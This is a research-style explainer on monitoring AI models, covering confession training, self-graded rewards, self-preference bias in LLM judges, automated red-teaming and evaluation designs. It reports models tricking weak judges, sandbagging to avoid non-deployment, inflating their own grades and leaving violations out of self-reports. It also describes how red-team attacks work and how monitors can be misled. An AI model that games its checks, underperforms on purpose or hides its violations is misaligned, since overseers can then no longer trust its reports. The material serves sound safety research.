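This reasoning is much weaker for violations that the judge would almost never find. Suppose the judge detects an unmentioned trick in 2% of cases, but misinterprets an honest explanation of it and marks it down in 10%. The model then scores better by not mentioning the trick. This probably doesn't apply to blatant cheating on a test, but it might apply to an agent that quietly did a less thorough job than it could have.

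OpenAI rewards answers and confessions separately but trains the same weights on both, so training on confessions could in principle change how the model answers. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of added weights that are inactive while the model does its main work. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) extends self-reporting to agents by training them to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave.

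### How accurate were the confessions?

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks meant to make it scheme, cheat, make up facts or break instructions. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%.

As OpenAI describes it, this figure is a share of all cases, not of violations, so it isn't comparable to the miss rates of action classifiers. The model would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

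In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions on the word-count task. During training, the model got better at tricking the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had got the word counts wrong. This is the best evidence that a confession can stay accurate while the main answer gets worse. However, Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, acknowledged on LessWrong that they hadn't repeated the experiment without confession training. Wu expects the confessions would have been much less accurate without it, but a model may simply get better at describing a trick as it uses it more.

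It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had violated an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. But when the researchers examined the untrained model's errors, they found no intentional omissions. Wu therefore thinks the improvement might come from more thorough reports, but doesn't rule out greater honesty. Wu also mentions that the judge used in training tended to rate longer confessions higher, and that false confessions became slightly more common in some tests. The tests used a different judge with different questions, so the model probably hadn't just learned what the training judge rated highly.

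If the untrained model wasn't hiding anything, these tests can't show whether confession training would work on a model that does hide things. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, but it studies a controlled setting and doesn't establish how common the problem is in deployed models.

Confessions got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The model had read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But an outside reader can't see a model's intention, whereas wrong answers are easy to find without a confession.

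Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for an outside monitor. In many cases, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, although adding confessions to the reasoning helped on some tests. Many of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't what confessions are for. Confessions also worked when the model had produced no written reasoning, so they could become more useful if future models' reasoning is harder to read. But because their structure is fixed, a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

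### Does self-attribution bias affect confessions?

Confessions use the previous-turn format, since the request for a confession follows an assistant message that contains the model's answer. When Khullar and colleagues published their results on LessWrong, Wu asked whether monitors judge their own actions more leniently than other models' actions. Wu was most curious about the previous-turn format because "that's what we use for Confessions".

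Wu also suggested how to make the comparison fair, since one model may be a stricter judge and another may write worse code. Suppose models A and B rate how suspicious some patches are on a ten-point scale. A gives its own patches a 3 and B gives its own a 5, for an average of 4. A gives B's patches a 6 and B gives A's a 4, for an average of 5. Each model appears once as judge and once as author in both averages, so differences in strictness and code quality cancel out, and the remaining one-point difference is favoritism.

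One of the researchers replied with a chart of models rating each other's code. Wu, somewhat surprised, concluded that the answer was "a straightforward 'Yes'". But the chart doesn't include any confessions. Its models gave numerical ratings without special training, while OpenAI's model had learned to check its answer against a list of instructions. The bias could be smaller or absent in confessions.

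The warning from Khullar and colleagues about tests on stored actions doesn't apply to the confession research, because the researchers measured accuracy on reports about things the model had really done, in the format they intend to use. If the model is too lenient toward itself, the missed violations are already counted in the 4.4%.

This protects the published error rate from the bias, but the confessions themselves may still have it. The same model might have caught more violations by reading the transcript in a new conversation, but OpenAI doesn't report that comparison. Testing on the model's own behavior also covers only the violations it commits. If it never leaks a confidential document during testing, the test doesn't show whether it would confess to a leak.

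Separating the rewards may not remove the bias either, since the models in the self-attribution experiments were too lenient even though no reward depended on their ratings. OpenAI reports that nearly all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. But a model that rates its own mistake too leniently could look the same as one that hasn't detected it. Scoring confessions for accuracy might still reduce the bias, provided the judge detects the violations that the model rates as acceptable.

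### What happens when a model's own grade is its reward?

Africa and Ting (2025) tested the opposite arrangement in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of doing the task. In their main condition, a model answers a question, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward.

Africa and Ting prove that this makes the top grade the best choice, whatever the quality of the answer. If honest grading earns at most 0.2 on a hard task, a grade of 1 earns at least 0.8 more. Choosing it doesn't reduce later rewards either, because the model can give itself a 1 in every round.

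Two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarizing news articles in one sentence. In a second condition, called Honest, the models received the same prompts and also graded themselves, but an outside score determined the reward. In a control condition, they gave no self-grade.

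When Llama's reward for summaries was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95, but accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for movie reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also graded itself too highly in arithmetic, but it still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

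In the Honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for arithmetic and movie reviews, but still about 0.55 for summaries. Using the grade as the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the inflation on summaries, through higher grades, worse summaries or both. The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the accuracy score for summaries, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference text, and a good summary can use different words.

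These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the reports earned their rewards in different ways:

| Training setup | Reward for the answer | Reward for the self-report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting, self-grade as reward | The model's own grade | The same grade | Inflation of 0.92 on summaries |
| Africa and Ting, Honest | Outside score of the answer | The same score, whatever the grade | Inflation of 0.55 on summaries |
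| OpenAI, confessions | The usual training rewards | Outside score of the confession's accuracy | Unconfessed violations in 4.4% of cases |

In the Honest condition, the model gained nothing by inflating its grade, but it wasn't rewarded for an accurate one either. OpenAI's method adds that reward. The table can't show how much the reward contributes, because the percentages and inflation scores measure different things and the models differ greatly in size.

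*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) supports the idea that training can improve a model's self-grades by tying them to an outside judge. The researchers alternated between reinforcement learning, which improved both the answers and the self-grades, and a phase that adjusted only the self-grades to match the judge's scores. The training used about 160 different examples. The improvement persisted when judges not used in training scored the answers.

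### When does a self-report add to an outside check?

A self-report is most useful when an admission can trigger an investigation but a clean report can't overrule another monitor's alarm. Suppose an outside monitor catches 80 of 100 violations, the model admits 60, and their errors are independent. If the developer investigates whenever either one flags a problem, it finds 92 violations. If a clean self-report can overrule the monitor, it finds only 48. In practice, the errors will probably overlap, especially if the monitor and the agent are related models, so adding self-reports would help less. Investigating every flag would also mean more false alarms.

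A confession may also contain information that the monitor lacks, such as a skipped step or a guess that the agent presented as fact. Because the confession comes after the answer, a developer can use it to correct a patch before release, but not to recall an email that the agent has already sent.

The developer also has to keep the incentives separate after the first round of training. If later training penalizes the answers that a model confessed to faking, the model again has a reason not to confess. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might distort their self-grades even without such a penalty, if they recognize that the grades influence whether a developer deploys them. Their experiments didn't test this, and OpenAI's confession tests involved only a small training run on one model.

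## What happens when the judge in a safety test is related to the tested model?

A judge may go easier on a model from its own family. Two studies from 2026 suggest this after adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, though neither can separate favoritism from shared standards. Judges also differ greatly in overall strictness, and in tests with deliberate attacks they often make the opposite mistake, reporting failures that never happened. The findings on self-attribution bias apply only partly here, because most of these judges read a transcript in a new conversation.

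### How does automated red-teaming work?

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model tries to provoke bad behavior in a target, the model under test. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. This loop can run thousands of times without a person reading the exchanges.

Methods differ in what the attacker learns from each attempt. In PAIR, the attacker rewrites its prompt according to the judge's score. In Crescendo, it starts with harmless questions, escalates, and tries a different approach when the target refuses. Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), makes small random changes to the characters in a prompt, collects up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) hid the scores from the attacker so that it couldn't adapt to the scoring.

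Repeated attempts make models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 200 such requests. When asked directly, the models fully complied 3.1% of the time on average. With PAIR and up to ten attempts, they fully complied about 75% of the time.

The judge's scores can affect the attack itself as well as the final count of failures. An attacker can use them to choose what to try next and which response to keep. Most of the attacks in *MUSE* also stop as soon as the judge finds full compliance.

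### How can a lenient judge mislead the search?

Suppose a developer tests an email agent with an attacker that has 100 attempts and two strategies. Fake instructions from a manager get the agent to leak documents in 40% of attempts, and flattery gets it to write insulting emails in 20%. The attacker tries each strategy ten times, then spends the other 80 attempts on whichever produced more reported failures. An accurate judge reports every failure. A lenient judge from the agent's own model family reports every insult but only a quarter of the leaks, because it accepts the agent's reasons for the rest.

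| Made-up example | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks reported in the first ten attempts | 4 | 1 |
| Insults reported in the first ten attempts | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy for the other 80 attempts | Fake instructions | Flattery |
| Real failures in all 100 attempts | 38 | 22 |
| Reported failures | 38 | 19 |

With the lenient judge, the developer would learn of 19 failures instead of 38, and would conclude that the agent's main problem is rudeness. Three of the missing failures are in the transcripts, where a careful reader could find them. The other 16 never happened, because the attacker stopped using the strategy that causes them.

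A lenient judge misdirects the attacker's search when it is more lenient toward some strategies than others. If it lowers every harm score by the same amount, it still ranks the strategies correctly, so the attacker keeps working on the right one. Uniform leniency may also push the attacker toward more blatant failures, because borderline ones no longer end the search. But the attacker may run out of attempts before finding one, and the developer then records that the target passed.

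### Does self-attribution bias apply to these judges?

Most red-team judges work in what Khullar and colleagues call the baseline format. The judge in *MUSE* receives the attacker's goal and the target's latest response, and the judge in *ADVERSA* also receives a scoring guide. Neither judge sees the earlier turns or has the response in its own earlier messages. The 20-point drop for phishing clicks is therefore no basis for predicting how a Claude judge would score a Claude transcript that isn't part of its own conversation.

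The bias is more relevant when the test ends with a question to the target. After a simulated leak, for example, a developer might ask the target whether it did anything risky and use the answer as the score. The bias could also appear if a developer loads the target's replies as the judge's own assistant messages instead of quoting them.

Even when it reads a quoted transcript, a related judge may still favor familiar text or share the target's standards and blind spots.

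A judge that sees only one response at a time may also miss a dangerous procedure that an attacker requests in small, harmless-looking pieces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *MUSE*.

### Do judges go easier on their own family?

The largest reported effect comes from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) collected 3,000 replies from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then used the same prompt to score every reply from 0 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and crisis handling.

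The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies an average of 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report the difference as 0.99 and call it a self-preference premium. The same calculation gives −0.12 for both the GPT-5 and the Claude judge, which they interpret as mild self-criticism.

This comparison mixes a judge's favoritism with its general strictness, the problem that Wu's method for comparing judges was meant to avoid. Across all 3,000 replies, the Gemini judge gave an average score of 4.56, the GPT-5 judge 4.05 and the Claude judge 3.67. A judge as strict as Claude can favor models from its own family and still give them lower scores than the other judges do on average.

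The published averages allow a rough correction. For each judge, the table below shows the gap between its scores and the other judges' scores for its own family's replies, minus the same gap for the other families' replies.

| Judge | Gap on its own family's replies | Gap on other families' replies | Leniency toward its own family after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | About +0.6 | About +0.4 |
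| GPT-5 | −0.12 | About 0 | About −0.1 |
| Claude | −0.12 | About −0.9 | About +0.8 |

The correction reverses the order. Claude, which had seemed slightly self-critical, now shows the most leniency toward its own family, because it was much harsher than the other judges toward OpenAI's and Google's replies but only slightly harsher toward Anthropic's.

However, much of Claude's 0.8 comes from the low scores it gave Gemini's replies, which averaged 2.68. Keeman and Keeman attribute these scores to Gemini's gentle style. Claude might simply score that style low, which would make it look biased in this calculation even if it doesn't favor its own family.

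Another possible explanation for Gemini's remaining 0.4 is that the Gemini judge overlooks serious failures in any model's replies. It flagged 9.7% of the crisis replies as failures, while the Claude judge flagged 30.8%. Among replies that should have kept an appropriate distance from the user, it flagged 5.4%, while the GPT-5 judge flagged 28.6%. The other judges gave Gemini's replies low scores, which suggests that those replies contained more failures than its competitors' did. A judge that misses failures would therefore look most lenient toward Gemini's replies even if it treated every model's replies the same way.

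The human evidence comes from one psychologist, who helped design the test and rated 173 of the replies that all three judges had scored. On crisis handling, the Gemini judge scored them 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did. This supports the view that Gemini was too lenient, but one person's ratings are weak evidence. Keido Labs, the Keemans' company, also presents its own judge model as the solution, so it has an interest in finding fault with the other judges.

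#### A better estimate from a child-safety test

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) corrected for the judges' strictness from the start. It tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as an adult seeking help to win a child's trust, or a teenager relying on a chatbot instead of other people. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored the responses. Opus 4.6 counted for 70% of the final score because that weighting agreed best with human raters.

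Two Claude models did best. Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 on 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0%. A Claude judge that favored Claude models would produce a similar result, so the researchers checked for bias.

A comparison of the failure rates that each judge would have produced alone showed no strong pattern of favoritism. Removing Opus 4.6 from the panel of judges also changed little, and its own failure rate remained relatively low.

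A logistic regression on 7,489 individual verdicts estimated how each of three factors changed the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict, with the other two held constant: which model wrote the response, which model judged it, and whether the two belonged to the same family. The coefficient for a shared family was −0.350, which means the odds were about 30% lower. If a judge would flag 30% of an unrelated model's responses, it would flag about 23% of comparable responses from its own family.

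The regression is better evidence than the first comparison because it separates favoritism from general strictness, so citing only the "no strong pattern" result would be misleading. But the regression's p-value (2 × 10⁻⁹) probably overstates the certainty, because each response appears in the data once for each judge. The regression also gives one average for all three judges, so we can't tell from it whether one of them is responsible for most of the leniency.

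The family effect is too small to explain the ranking. After the correction for family, GPT-5.4's responses still had a coefficient of 1.834 relative to Opus 4.6's, about five times the size of the family effect. A developer can therefore trust a large gap between two models more than the exact failure rate of either one.

#### Favoritism or shared standards?

A judge can be lenient toward its own model family without recognizing which responses came from that family. In *CAREBench*, GPT-5.4 often refused a dangerous request and then offered a supposedly safe alternative that still helped with the original goal. If GPT-5.4 treats such alternatives as responsible, it will write them when tested and accept them when judging. It would accept them from other models too, but its own responses contain more of them, so the regression would count this as leniency toward its own family.

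The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias. Hiding the name of the model that wrote a response may stop a judge from favoring that name, but it can't change the judge's criteria for a good response. A test that relies on this judge would therefore keep missing the same kind of failure.

#### A direct test that was too small

In *ADVERSA*, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each served as both target and judge. Owiredu-Ashley recorded which scores a model gave to its own responses, so the experiment could in principle measure self-judging directly. But it included only 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three targets.

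Most of the roughly 112 scores each judge gave were for plain refusals, where a lenient judge and a strict one will usually agree. Only four attacks succeeded. In all four, every judge, including the model that had written the response, scored it at least 4 out of 5 for compliance. This is mildly reassuring, but a judge that misses half of its own failures would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time.

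Owiredu-Ashley planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them, and concludes that the data can't establish the direction or size of any bias. The experiment is a useful template for measuring such bias, but its results neither support nor contradict the other two studies.

### How often do judges report failures that didn't happen?

Before the main tests in *MUSE*, Wang and colleagues compared two possible judges on the same 190 responses. GPT-4o found full compliance in 23 of them (12.1%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (4.7%). GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, so a simple bias toward its own model would have made it report fewer failures, not more.

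This still doesn't rule out favoritism, because the comparison covers responses from all six targets and doesn't show how each judge scored GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also played the attacker, and a judge might overestimate how often its own attacks succeed. The comparison shows more clearly that two judges from the same developer can produce failure rates that differ by a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was less likely to declare an attack successful and was neither the attacker nor a target. It still declared too many attacks successful. On 140 responses that people also labeled, it caught 94% of the cases they considered full compliance, but they disagreed with 42% of its full-compliance verdicts. Many of these disagreements were over whether the target had complied fully or only partly, which people also found hard to decide.

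Attacks appear to make responses harder to judge. WildGuard, an open safety classifier from a different model family, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 98.3% of responses to direct requests but only 62.1% of responses to multi-turn attacks. Part of this drop occurs because WildGuard also counts partial compliance as harmful. Counting it as harmful for GPT-5.2 as well raised agreement on the multi-turn attacks to 77.9%.

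#### An audit of 6,642 responses

The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* carried out a much larger human check. They ran five attack methods on four open models and collected responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these responses from 1 to 5 and counted anything from 3 upward as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper gives this group's share as 78%, but it also reports that ratings became rarer as they became more severe, so the two percentages are probably swapped.)

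The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful according to the human ratings. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the score at which a judge labels a response harmful wouldn't have fixed this. AUROC measures how well a judge separates harmful from harmless responses across all such thresholds, with 0.5 equal to chance. For one judge, JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

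These were unusually difficult cases. Every response had already triggered one judge, so the set contained few of the obvious refusals that make up most red-team transcripts. The same judges would probably look much better on a random sample. The audit also left out harmful responses that the first judge missed, so it can reveal false alarms but can't measure the leniency that a developer would worry about in a related judge.

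#### Why searching multiplies false alarms

Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one response as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses. An attack that produces 1,000 responses, all harmless, then has a 63% chance of being wrongly counted as successful.

Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to false alarms because it collects so many responses. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper multiplied each reported rate by the share of the judge's harmful verdicts that people agreed with. The same correction would reduce PAIR's 75% success rate in *MUSE* to about 43%, but this estimate is crude because people checked a mix of attacks, not PAIR alone.

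A search can also lead the attacker toward responses that only look harmful to the judge. In several attacks tracked as they progressed, human raters didn't consistently rate later responses as more harmful. The attacker may therefore spend its attempts on a strategy that doesn't work, whereas with the email agent it neglected one that did.

A judge's false alarms and its leniency toward a related model can offset each other in the total number of failures it reports. If the tested model has 20 real failures and the judge misses 10 of them but adds 10 false alarms, the reported total is still correct. The developer would nevertheless try to fix 10 problems that don't exist and leave 10 real ones in place.

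### What do developers disclose about their judges?

Anthropic often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude judge might be lenient toward a model it recognizes as itself or another Claude model, on purpose or by accident.

To test this, Anthropic gave its models synthetic transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript to either Claude or another company's model, and the judge scored how safely the agent had behaved.

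In this test, the label barely affected the newer Opus models, but Haiku 4.5 showed favoritism, especially when the system prompt included a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of the four versions of the test. The company tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and its shift was less than 0.1 points out of 10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

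Anthropic generated all the transcripts with a smaller model that wasn't one of the judges, to avoid also testing whether a judge could recognize its own work. This makes the result easy to interpret but narrow. It shows that the newer Opus models hardly favor the name Claude, but not whether they favor text a related model wrote or share that model's standards and blind spots. The result is therefore compatible with the leniency in *CAREBench*, where the judges scored real responses from their own families.

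A small average shift could also hide a larger one on the transcripts that contain unacceptable behavior. If those were a quarter of all transcripts and the label affected only their scores, an overall average shift of 0.2 points would mean their scores shifted by 0.8 points on average.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, Opus 4.7, summarized training transcripts for review and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 took part in the automated audit. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's scores may reflect that model's biases, and it relies on the label test as evidence that favoritism isn't a major factor.

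Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview may agree that an action was harmless because it was, or because both learned from similar training to overlook the danger. The second possibility should be taken seriously because the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for some kinds of harmful request, its judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human raters.

A related reviewer can still be useful. Anthropic had Mythos Preview read a nearly finished draft of the Opus 4.8 assessment, along with internal discussions about it. Mythos Preview found the draft mostly accurate but objected that none of the tests looked for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. This objection suggests that a reviewer doesn't always protect models from its own family. But it doesn't show how many failures Mythos Preview would miss when reading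 thousands of transcripts.

### What can outside testers add?

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In an exchange like this, the company running the test has no reason to protect the target, but the judge isn't necessarily neutral. If Anthropic used a Claude judge for both companies' models, leniency toward Claude could make OpenAI's models look worse by comparison. The Claude judge's low scores for Gemini in *aipsy-judge* show why a company should also have people or another company's judge check its unfavorable findings about a competitor.

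The UK's AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs both tested Opus 4.8. Outside testers like these can choose their own scenarios and notice problems that the developer didn't think to look for. But if they use a Claude judge to score the transcripts, they may reproduce the judge's blind spots.

Replacing the attacker can matter even more than replacing the judge. In *MUSE*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker for most tests, then repeated 50 of the harmful requests with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker and the same judge. The average success rate rose from 25% to 69% for the Crescendo attack method and from 69% to 83% for PAIR. Even with a perfect judge, a developer that used only GPT-4o as the attacker would have greatly underestimated how often the targets could fail.

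Models assigned to attack another model sometimes refuse. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an adversarial prompt. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a version of Llama to write the attacks, but it still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. If a tester counts these refusals as attacks the target resisted, the target looks safer than it is. In longer trial runs, the attacker also drifted from its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights.

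Outside testers who want to find the failures a judge missed need to read some transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 10,000 transcripts. Rereading those 50 will uncover the false alarms but none of the missed failures. If 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 100, contain a missed failure, a person who reads 300 unflagged transcripts chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

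## Which evaluation designs separate the action from its author?

A developer can easily remove the effect of the conversation format by having the monitor judge the action in a new conversation that contains the same facts. Removing a judge's preference for its own work is harder, and one attempt made it worse. Errors that the judge shares with the author are the hardest to remove, because another model may make them too. Catching them usually takes evidence that doesn't come from a model.

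Suppose an agent deletes a folder of customer records, and a monitor rates the risk at 4 out of 10. That rating could have several causes, which the developer can't distinguish from the number alone. The deletion may be fairly safe, perhaps because the records are duplicates, in which case a low rating is appropriate. But the rating may also be low because the deletion appears in the monitor's own earlier message (an effect of format), because the monitor recognizes the command as one it would write itself, or because the monitor and the agent both wrongly treat the records as backed up (a shared error).

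### Put the same facts in a new conversation

In the simplest design, a user message in a new conversation contains the action and the facts needed to judge it. For the deleted folder, those facts would include the user's request, the folder's contents and any check the agent ran before deleting it.

Comparing this design with a follow-up question is fair only if both conversations contain the same information. Suppose an email agent forwards a contract to an outside address, and the user had earlier written that this address belongs to the company's lawyer. If the developer copies only the email into the new conversation, the monitor may rate the risk at 8 there and at 3 in the follow-up because only the follow-up includes the user's message about the lawyer. This gap could be mistaken for a large self-attribution bias.

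To avoid this, the developer can write one record of the case and use it in both conversations, changing only whether the action appears in an assistant message or a user message. The rating scale and the tense should also be the same. The tense differed in the phishing tests, which compared a possible click with a completed one.

A deployed monitor doesn't need this symmetry. Anthropic, for example, leaves the agent's prose out of auto mode's record. To tell which change helped, a developer who wants to do the same should first measure the effect of the format with identical records, then remove the prose and measure again.

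Grading the action in a new conversation removes the effect of the format but requires a separate model call. The monitor may still recognize its own style in the quoted text, and it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### What did Cross-Context Review test?

Song's Cross-Context Review is the most direct test of this design for reviewing documents and code. The reviewer received only the finished work, in a new conversation. Song compared this method with three other ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors, and ran each method three times on all 30 pieces of work. The scores are F1 percentages.

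| Type of review | What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The work | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same conversation | The work and its full history | 25.7 | 28.6 | Excluded | 27.1 |
| New conversation with the request | The work and the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same conversation | The full history and the first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

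A different type of review did best in each run. Averaged over the runs, the new conversation clearly beat only the second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its lead over the version with the original request could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Song therefore recommends a new conversation only for developers who want a second review.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of format, because the reviewer in the original conversation had access to what the user had wanted and how the work had developed, while the reviewer in a new conversation had only the result. The model also reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original conversation but in English in the new ones. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared its findings with a Korean answer key and may have given the English reviews too little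 credit.

Adding the original request to the new conversation didn't help and may have hurt. Many of Song's planted errors, such as a contradiction or a wrong number, can be found in the work itself, but whether an agent may delete a folder depends on what the user asked for. The result therefore doesn't show that an action classifier works better without the user's request.

Song estimates that a review in a new conversation takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work.

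### Subtract the shift on another model's actions

The format may make a monitor more lenient toward any action, whoever took it. To find out how much of the leniency is specific to the monitor's own actions, a developer can measure the shift on those and subtract the shift on another model's:

Attribution effect = (own follow-up − own baseline) − (other follow-up − other baseline)

In this invented example, a monitor rates the risk of actions from 0 to 10. In a follow-up, the developer puts another model's actions into assistant messages without telling the monitor where they came from.

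| Whose actions | Baseline rating | Follow-up rating | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's own | 6.5 | 4.5 | −2.0 |
| Another model's | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Difference | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.6 |

The gap in the follow-up ratings is −3.1, of which −1.6 is the attribution effect. The other −1.5 comes from the actions, since the monitor also rated its own actions 1.5 points lower in the baseline format, where they didn't appear to be its own. A developer who looked only at the follow-up ratings might attribute the whole gap to favoritism.

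The −1.5 doesn't prove that the monitor's own actions were safer. If the monitor recognizes its own style in a quoted action, or makes the same errors as the agent, its baseline rating will also be too low. The subtraction removes whatever affects both formats equally, so a monitor that always rates its own work two points too low would show no attribution effect. The developer needs labels from another source to check the −1.5.

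The scale can also distort the result. An action with a baseline rating of 1 can fall by only one point, whereas an action rated 8 can fall by up to eight. Comparing actions with similar baseline ratings reduces this problem.

Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches, and the resulting grids contain the shifts this formula needs. The method requires actions from a second model and four sets of ratings instead of one, and it measures only the bias. A developer deciding whether to use a follow-up question should look at the full shift of −2.0 on the monitor's own actions, since users will be exposed to all of it.

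### Does the judge favor its own answers, or are they better?

When a judge compares two quoted answers and picks its own, format doesn't affect the choice, but its answer may really be better. Researchers have developed several ways to correct for such differences in quality, mostly for judges that choose between two answers rather than rate the risk of an action.

One correction compares the judge's choices with gold judgments, which are more neutral estimates of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer and subtracts the share in which the gold judge picks that answer. This difference between the biased judge and the gold judge is called the DBG score, and a positive score indicates self-preference.

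For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of comparisons. The gold judgment favored Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points, which means it slightly underrated its own answers. Using Llama as the reference instead would suggest that Qwen slightly favors itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same comparisons.

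The mathematics behind the score assumes that the judge adds a bias, b, to the true difference in quality, δ. A function called the sigmoid, written σ, turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

DBG score = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

The same bias produces different DBG scores depending on the opponent's strength. With δ = 1 and b = 0.5, the bias raises the probability that the judge picks its own answer from 73% to 82%, a DBG score of about 9 points. If the judge's answers are far better, with δ = 4, the same bias adds less than one point, because an unbiased judge would already pick them 98% of the time. DBG scores are therefore hard to compare between judges that faced opponents of very different strength.

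The gold judgments came from a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the panel preferred the larger of two Llama models in 66% of cases and human raters did so in 63%. The panel and the humans picked the same answer in only 74 pairs, and given those percentages, chance alone would produce about 54 matches. The panel is therefore better at estimating how often a model wins than at judging an individual pair.

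When a task has a known answer, researchers can check the judge's choices against it and don't need a panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, exam questions and code with tests. It calls self-preference legitimate if the judge picks its own correct answer over a wrong one, and harmful if the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. On math problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it favored its own. But when its own solution was the wrong one, the model still chose it in 86% of comparisons.

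These results help explain why researchers disagree about strong models. Larger models show less bias than small ones on the DBG score, but they often have a higher rate of harmful self-preference. The DBG score averages over all comparisons, and a strong model is seldom wrong, so favoring its own answers on the few questions it gets wrong hardly affects the average. The harmful rate is more relevant for a safety monitor, whose purpose is to catch those rare failures.

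Another approach avoids the quality problem by comparing only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers, and treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They then measured how often each judge picked its own answer from such a pair and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include its own answers. They excluded judges that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, since a judge that guesses would look unbiased.

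The 0.25 margin is narrow, given that the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Averaging their scores reduces the noise, but some of the pairs counted as equal probably aren't.

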